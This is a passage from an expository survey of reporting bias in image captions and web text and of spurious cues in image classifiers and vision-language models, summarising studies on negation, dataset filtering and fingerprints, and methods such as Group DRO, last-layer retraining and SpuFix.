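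Leaving negation out of captions, though, also taught the models something false. Three of the four captions in that test deny something true of the object, so a model that ignores "not" will pick a caption whose attribute fits the picture and get the answer wrong. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's score on this test was roughly 100 minus its score at recognising the same attributes, as one would expect if "not" had no effect.

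People caption what is in the picture, so the word "toaster" is strong evidence that the picture shows one. Only about one in a thousand LAION captions describes something as absent from the picture. A model that assumes everything mentioned is present is therefore almost always right in training, as is a classifier that recognizes a tench by the fingers holding it.

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, measured the same weakness in OpenAI's CLIP. The model chose the right caption 69.1% of the time when that caption described only what was present, but 6.8% of the time when it stated only what was absent, below the 25% expected from guessing.

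They then improved the results without retraining CLIP. A small text program found the negated object in each caption, CLIP scored how well the picture matched that object, and a formula turned a strong match into a low score for the caption. With a CLIP model trained on LAION, accuracy on the whole test rose from 24.8% to 82.4%. Part of the gain came from comparing the options with one another, but the model could clearly recognise the objects already.

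Writers similarly mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual, so a simple count of the colours mentioned suggests that bananas are usually green. If writers never mentioned the colour, text would contain no direct evidence about it, rather than misleading evidence.

### Asking for the missing words

If people leave these things out because nobody needs them, they should include them when asked. To test this, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection made for Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

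| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | All four requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same each time, so the instructions must account for most of the difference. LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions, and their captions included more of both than COCO's, but no more about time. COCO's original instructions told workers not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, which helps explain why its captions rarely do.

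Asking for longer captions only partly filled in what annotators leave out. When the researchers reused the COCO instructions with a 50-word minimum, about twice as many captions mentioned position or number, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a reference to before or after.

Most of the numbers people wrote were "two", because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything. Better instructions can't make up for what photographers leave out. New instructions may also create new habits. A worker who has to include a negation can save time by writing "there are no people" for every picture, much as the writers of inference examples reused "not".

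The study shows that instructions change captions, but there is less evidence that the new captions would improve a model. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a full training set, so they gave LLaVA-1.5-13B extra training on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions about pictures, so the experiment tests the value of more counting data, not of the new captions.

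### Newer models

Several of the 2024 commercial models that Kamath and colleagues tested were already nearly perfect on position. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so it isn't clear whether the models succeeded because of scale, captions written on purpose, or both.

Many models have since become even better at judging position. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on the "on" and "under" photographs from the same test. On relative-position questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-4o scored 77%, GPT-5 90% and GPT-6 Astra 93%.

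Other tests are harder. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 43% of questions about spatial relations, where people scored 89%, and 80% of counting questions, where people scored 100%. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) found that counting only the objects that meet some condition was a bottleneck for every model it tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Missing captions probably don't explain all of this. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on single shapes cut out of a larger picture and concluded that most of the model's counting errors didn't come from missing or misreading shapes. In *StateSight*, Lin (2026) asked models to count connected groups of squares in a grid. GPT-5.5 was right 28.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 7.3%, while people averaged 64.3%. The people's score suggests that the puzzle is hard, and it is hard to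 see how ordinary captions could have taught it.

Layout habits can also interfere with words about position. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) asked 19 models to find items in screenshots, and 15 did better with "left of" than with "right of". The average gap was 17 points. Designers of Western software tend to put buttons and main controls on the left, so a model biased towards that side will more often be right about "left of". The models also used the words, since they picked different items for "left of" and "right of".

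Negation remains difficult for at least the smaller models. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested open models on questions such as "Which animal is not standing?" With two options per question, Qwen3VL-8B got 70.6% right and InternVL3-8B 65.1%. Adding the general form of the question and one sentence of advice on how to answer it to the prompt raised these scores to 75.5% and 79.1%. The models already had some of the necessary ability, as did Pokhrel and colleagues' CLIP models. The only large commercial model tested was GPT-4o, so the results don't settle how well the leading models of late 2026 handle negation.

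### Writing for a kind of reader

Whole genres are also written for an audience. News covers what has changed, encyclopedias cover people whom readers might look up, reviews are written for people who may buy the product, and textbooks begin with clear-cut cases. Pages written to rank well in search engines repeat the words people search for.

For this reason, Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to differ between genres. They recount that Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once produced the inference that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Its records included only famous people from that period, because those are the people later writers bother to describe.

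Genre is also a useful cue for a language model, which learns by predicting the next word. After an opening like "Arrived on time, but the strap broke", a complaint or a star rating is much more likely than a chemical formula. A model can lower its prediction error by recognising that the text is a review.

Many developers influence which genres a model learns from most by filtering web pages with a program that favours text resembling a reference collection. *AboutMe* (2024) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and RedPajama among the models and datasets that used such filters. The reference text came from Wikipedia, books, or pages linked from Wikipedia or Reddit.

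In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. They trained a simple classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. News sites dominated the pages popular on Reddit, and 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. They then used the classifier to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

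The filter scored school articles lower than professional news. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The filter probably favours text written for strangers, such as a news report that has to name a school where a student writing for classmates could say "our gym".

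Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. Each effect was small (doubling local house prices added one point), and all the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. The writers' circumstances therefore affected the scores less than the subject and style of their articles did.

The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy received similar scores. For essays from English-language exams, the scores correlated far more strongly with the essay question than with the examiners' grades, and essays about advertising scored highest. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

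Blocklists, which remove pages containing certain words, can exclude people more directly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that the blocklist for C4, a widely used web collection, was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalised groups.

Choices like these make each collection recognisable. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) repeated the "Name That Dataset" game with text. A small language model identified which of six sources a passage came from with 98.25% accuracy, though the sources included program code, Wikipedia and scientific papers, which people can also tell apart easily.

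C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are text collections that different teams filtered from the same web archive in similar ways. A model still identified which collection a text came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, the model scored about 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

Mansour and Heckel then looked for the cues that separate C4 from FineWeb, training a new classifier after each change to the text.

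| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence by GPT-4o mini | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten freely, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

Formatting mattered a great deal, and much of it comes from the software that extracts text from web pages. These cues are closer to a photograph's JPEG settings than to a writer's sense of an audience. Some of the signal remained after the formatting was removed, so the collections also differ in vocabulary and subject. For example, FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered for educational content, has many more passages about science and education.

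Models reproduce these differences. Mansour and Heckel had three language models, each trained on a different collection, generate text from a single opening word or word fragment. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the source of the generated text 89.15% of the time, almost the same as for the originals (89.76%).

A single model can also keep several genres apart. When a model trained on books, program code, Wikipedia and general web pages generated text freely, the classifier sorted its output into the four sources in roughly the proportions of the training data. This should have been much harder if the model had blended them into one average style. The experiment measured subject, wording and format together, so it doesn't show whether a model believes different things when it writes as an encyclopedia and as an advertisement.

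Language models trained on one kind of text are worse at predicting other kinds. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on equal amounts of text and measured their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. On passages from C4, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5, and one trained only on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages had 43.5. A model trained on a mixture of seven collections scored 32.8, even though only a seventh of its training text came from C4.

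## Finding and removing learned habits

Researchers who suspect a cue can test it, for example by adding the same logo to pictures of every kind of truck. Knowing which cues to suspect is harder. ImageNet-1k is too large to check by hand for fingers and watermarks, but trained networks can narrow the search.

### Units that respond to the wrong thing

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined the last layer before a network's answer. In their network, a ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 units. Each unit outputs one number per picture, and a category's score is a weighted sum of those numbers. To find the units that mattered most for "drake", for example, they averaged each unit's output over the pictures the network called drakes, multiplied that average by the unit's weight for the category, and kept the five units with the largest results.

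The network had adversarial training, using pictures with small changes designed to fool it. Such networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but people can more often tell what their units respond to.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then judged the units. They looked at the five pictures that produced the highest output, heat maps of the regions responsible, and copies of the pictures altered to raise the output further. The altered copies help when a heat map covers two things. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that category.

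The survey covered 232 categories. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of category and unit to be spurious, and these came from 93 categories. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. One of the units for "Band-Aid" responded to fingers, presumably because people photograph plasters while someone is wearing them.

The workers saw only five pictures per unit, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements held for the 65 training pictures that produced the unit's highest outputs. In a second survey, workers compared the top five of these pictures with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both sets, an error rate of 5%.

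To measure the effect on an ordinary ResNet-50, the researchers added faint noise to the highlighted regions. Noise on the fingers lowered accuracy on Band-Aids by 41.5 percentage points. Without noise, the network correctly classified 95.4% of drakes. Its accuracy on them fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise covered a spurious region such as the water, and by at most 4.6 points when it covered part of the bird.

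In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some part of the object. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging part of the object.

### Feeders without hummingbirds

A unit may respond to bird feeders even though a feeder alone wouldn't make the network answer "hummingbird". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues that are enough by themselves to make the network give an answer.

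They also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but examined combinations of units instead of single ones. About 15% of the hummingbird training pictures show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, so the outputs of some units rise and fall together depending on the feeder. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding such joint variation, separates these patterns into components. The category's score for a picture is then exactly

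score = constant + α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + …

where each α is the contribution of one component.

For each category, a program took the 128 components that varied most. For each component, it started from a plain grey picture and changed the pixels to raise that component. It then kept the ten components whose pictures gave the classifier the most confidence in the category. If such a picture showed a feeder but no bird, and the classifier was still confident, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce that confidence.

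A machine learning researcher judged the ten components for each category and marked 337 as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet-1k. A second person checked the 337 and disagreed about 15, which left 322 in 233 categories.

The team then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages by a component's contribution, and added pictures from Flickr where OpenImages had too few. Four classifiers all labeled feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They even labeled bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet category. These results are more convincing than the noise test because they come from ordinary, unaltered photographs.

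Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet by collecting, for each of 100 cues, 75 pictures that show the cue without the category it usually accompanies. They scored classifiers by AUC, here the chance that a genuine picture of the category gets a higher probability for it than a picture with only the cue. ConvNeXt-L, a large network trained on ImageNet-1k, scored 0.803, so it ranked the cue-only picture higher about one time in five. The researchers kept only pictures that at least two of their four classifiers had got wrong, so this isn't the rate at which cues such as feeders mislead classifiers in general.

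### Data or training method

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the *Salient ImageNet* survey to all 1,000 categories. People judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of category and unit to be spurious, spread over 357 categories. Whether a unit is spurious depends on the category. A unit that responds to flowers, for instance, is proper evidence for a daisy but not for a monarch butterfly.

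They then sorted each category's pictures by how strongly its spurious units responded. The otter pictures, for example, range from otters in water at one end to otters on land at the other. They compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten validation pictures at each end. Every model was less accurate without the spurious cues, by 10 to 30 percentage points.

The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large between categories as between models. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's reliance on spurious cues depends far more on its training data than on how it was trained.

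The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because the training data hardly varied. All the models except the CLIP ones had trained on ImageNet, and the CLIP models held up unusually well without the cues. Chance would also make the categories vary more than the models, because each category's gap came from 20 pictures and each model's came from 7,140. A few hard pictures could also give one category a large gap in every model, which would raise the correlation.

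Kauffmann and colleagues put more of the blame on the learning method, partly because the encoders they studied relied on different parts of the angler to match photographs of fish. Their test on finding manufacturing defects gives a cleaner comparison. A simple program compared the pixels in a picture of each product with those in pictures of intact products, and reported a defect if the differences were large. They tried three versions that differed only in how much more weight they gave to one large pixel difference than to several small ones.

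They then switched to resizing software that produced smoother pictures. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed defects and false alarms, the version that gave the least extra weight to large differences fell from 0.93 to 0.74. The other two fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and from 0.91 to 0.83. All three had the same reference pictures and the same change in software, so the differences in how far they fell must come from the method.

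The two conclusions are partly about different things. The data determine which cues predict a label, while the method affects which of those cues a network learns. Most of the models Moayeri and colleagues tested were finished classifiers trained on the same labels, whereas the fish experiment examined encoders trained without category labels.

An experiment that varied both would help to reconcile them. Researchers could make several versions of a fish collection, each with a different share of anglers, train every method on every version, and measure reliance with the same test throughout. Stojnić and colleagues did something close to this for compression traces. They changed the link between JPEG settings and categories while keeping the method the same, and separately changed the training method while keeping the pictures the same. Both changes affected how sensitive the network was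 to the traces, so neither the data nor the method alone fully explains that sensitivity.

### Rebalancing, retraining and subtracting

If developers know which training pictures contain a cue, they can balance the groups. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water, and landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land are rare, so ordinary training gives them little weight. The simplest remedy is to train on equal numbers from each group. Group DRO instead keeps all the pictures and gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a rerun of this method in which accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 74.1% to 86.3%.

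Developers can also retrain only the last layer, using a balanced set of pictures. This approach assumes that the rest of the network already recognises the bird and that the last layer gives the background too much weight. It raised the worst group's accuracy to 92.2% in the same comparison.

Moayeri and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet without sorting the pictures into groups by hand. They retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 pictures with the weakest cues in each of the 357 categories. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per category didn't have this effect.

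Last-layer retraining relies on the network having already learned useful features of the objects themselves, which it may not have done. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues, such as a coloured border. The cues worked so well that the network learned little about the animals. Retraining the last layer on pictures with randomised cues raised accuracy on the worst group to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when Alavi retrained the whole network.

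SpuFix, the remedy from Neuhaus and colleagues, needs no retraining and no further labels. It subtracts the contributions of the components that people marked as spurious, but only when they are positive:

new score = score − Σ max(α<sub>spurious</sub>, 0)

SpuFix stops a feeder from counting in favour of "hummingbird". On the network originally analysed, it raised the AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Applying SpuFix to another classifier requires finding the combination of that classifier's units that best follows the same component from the original network. The gains are smaller on these classifiers. ConvNeXt-L's AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 with no loss of accuracy, so most of its reliance on spurious cues remained, even for the cues that SpuFix targets.

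### Removing one cue when there are several

A picture can contain more than one misleading cue. To study this, Li and colleagues made UrbanCars, a set of pictures that each show a car against a city or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

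The table gives accuracy for each combination, calculated from the averages they report. "Unusual" means that the cue doesn't match the car.

| Training | Both usual | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced by background | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced by object | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
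| Balanced by both | 71.4% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing by background almost stopped the background from hurting accuracy, but accuracy on pictures whose only unusual cue was an object fell by 30 points. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one shortcut amplifies another. Balancing by both cues avoids this but requires labels for both. It also discards about 99% of the training pictures, because so few have both cues unusual.

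The gap can widen even if the network doesn't rely more on the remaining cue. With ordinary training, an unusual object lowered performance by 13 points when the background was usual and by 54 when it wasn't. After balancing by background, the drop was 37 or 38 points either way. The network may have relied on the object about as much as before, but could no longer use the background to correct its mistakes.

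Balancing by object had a different result. An unusual background now led to a drop of 63 to 65 points, compared with 17 or 58 before, so the network probably did rely more on the background. But this network had trained on only a tenth of the pictures, which may have made it worse at recognising cars.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Altering the backgrounds in training increased the effect of the watermark on the "carton" category from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures out of 50. Li and colleagues deal with several cues at once by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were unusual from 69.2 points to 5.9, but the method still requires a list of the cues.

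*MiMu* (2025), a method for removing several shortcuts at once, left open the question of how shortcuts interact. Alavi has since answered it for a simplified linear model in which the object and each cue have their own weight. Cues that match the label add their weight to the object's, and cues that don't match subtract theirs. The model's answer is correct if the total is above zero.

Suppose a model gives a weight of 5 to the object, 6 to the background and 4 to a watermark (invented numbers). If only the background misleads, the total is 5 − 6 + 4 = 3, and the answer is right because the total is positive. Training the model to ignore the watermark lowers the total to −1, which makes the answer wrong. If both the background and the watermark mislead, the same training raises the total from −5 to −1, and the answer is still wrong. Removing a cue can hurt some groups, but in this additive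 model it never lowers accuracy in the worst group.

Alavi found the same pattern in a network trained on bird photographs with varied backgrounds and watermarks. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both the backgrounds and the watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

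Stojnić and colleagues found that weakening the traces of compression also weakened the other camera traces, the opposite of the Whac-A-Mole result. This is most likely because these traces overlap in the pixels, whereas a background and a cow have much less in common.

The strength of the link between a cue and a category may matter too. Both cues in UrbanCars match the car 95% of the time, so removing either takes away a strong predictor. The natural link between compression and ImageNet's categories is very weak, so a network loses little by not using it. To separate the explanations, researchers could tie two different traces strongly to the same categories and then remove one. If overlap is the explanation, reliance on the other trace should still fall.

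### Removing cues that nobody has listed

Removing unlisted cues requires outside information. Alavi points out that two causal accounts can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on which feature will still work elsewhere. If every tench in a collection were in someone's hands, nothing in the pictures or labels would show that "tench" meant the fish rather than the hands.

Some newer methods get this information from other models. Alavi's method compares the pictures a classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence with those it gets right with the highest confidence. A vision-language model captions both groups, and a language model turns the differences into a list of suspected cues. The method then edits pictures to add or remove each cue and measures the change in the classifier's score. If the change is larger than an irrelevant edit produces, the method retrains the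 classifier on edited pictures.

This procedure identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars, and gender in CelebA's blond-hair task. But it also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 edits that were chosen to be irrelevant, because almost any large edit changes the score of a picture the model classifies very confidently. The false alarms disappeared after Alavi compared each edit with an irrelevant edit of the same kind, such as replacing one background with another of the same type.

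The table compares several remedies by their accuracy on the group with the worst results. "Exact edits" cleanly replace a known cue, which is possible only when researchers have assembled the pictures from separate parts.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
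| Exact edits from a hand-made list | 94.0% | 94.1% | |
| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Generated edits helped much less than exact ones, mainly because the editing program often failed to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in the Waterbirds and UrbanCars tests changed the background. Checking the edits also matters. In the test with birds and watermarks, Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong kind of bird while keeping the old label. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

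Results for the same remedy can also differ a lot between studies. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on UrbanCars with labels for both cues, accuracy was about 45% on images where both cues were unusual, compared with Alavi's 86.9%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers seldom compare these methods directly and often make different assumptions about the data. It adds that nobody yet knows how best to remove shortcuts from models trained first on a large general dataset and then on a small specific one, which is now the usual practice.

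### More data and better labels

A larger collection helps if it includes pictures that break the habit. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-9, which puts objects from nine broad categories on new backgrounds. The table shows how many points of accuracy large image models lost when the background came from a random category instead of the object's own.

| Model | First trained on | Points lost |
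|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | ImageNet-1k | 6.5 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1k | 3.5 |
| CLIP | OpenAI's web collection | 3.7 |
| CLIP | 400 million pairs from LAION | 4.5 |
| SWAG, only last layer retrained | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 7.3 |
| SWAG, whole network retrained | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 2.9 |

Both CLIP models lost less than the network trained on ImageNet's labels. But MAE, which first learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures, did slightly better than CLIP without training on any extra pictures. SWAG was either the best or the worst model in the table, depending on how the researchers adapted it to ImageNet. So the amount of data can't explain most of these differences.

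Better labels may help more than extra pictures. ImageNet-21k, the full collection, has categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing the feeder from the bird. Neuhaus and colleagues compared versions of ConvNeXt-L on Spurious ImageNet. The version trained on ImageNet-1k alone scored 0.803, and one trained first on ImageNet-21k scored 0.910. A version trained first on LAION's two billion image-text pairs, a far larger dataset than ImageNet-21k, scored 0.879. The versions also differed in other ways, such as picture size. Even with the better labels, some misleading cues remained, and classifiers still tended to mistake an American flag for a flagpole.

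### Objects that aren't there

Vision-language models make similar mistakes with feeders. Hosseini and colleagues found that a feeder was the cue that most often made LLaVA report a bird in pictures without one. LLaVA learned from a much broader mix of pictures and text than ImageNet, so variety alone didn't remove the association.

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) automated the search for such errors. They tested PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT on 380 kinds of object, and found 950,000 real pictures in which a model reported an object that wasn't there. The errors recurred on similar pictures, which formed more than 19,000 groups. These totals don't give an error rate, because the method looks specifically for failures. Training PaliGemma further on the pictures it got wrong reduced its false reports.

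Similar content within a group doesn't prove which part of the picture caused the error. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used image generators to make altered versions of pictures and measure the effect of objects that often occur together. All the models tested were susceptible to this effect, but to different degrees.

PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT date from 2024, so the *DASH* results don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 make these errors. Researchers are also still working on how to detect false reports. A common method flags likely ones by measuring the model's attention to the picture as it writes each word. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found this signal unreliable, because attention also depends on the word's position in the description and whether the object has been mentioned before. When the researchers pooled words from different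 positions, the apparent link between attention and false reports disappeared or reversed. They therefore trained their own detector on balanced examples, to make it rely on signals from inside the model instead of a word's position.
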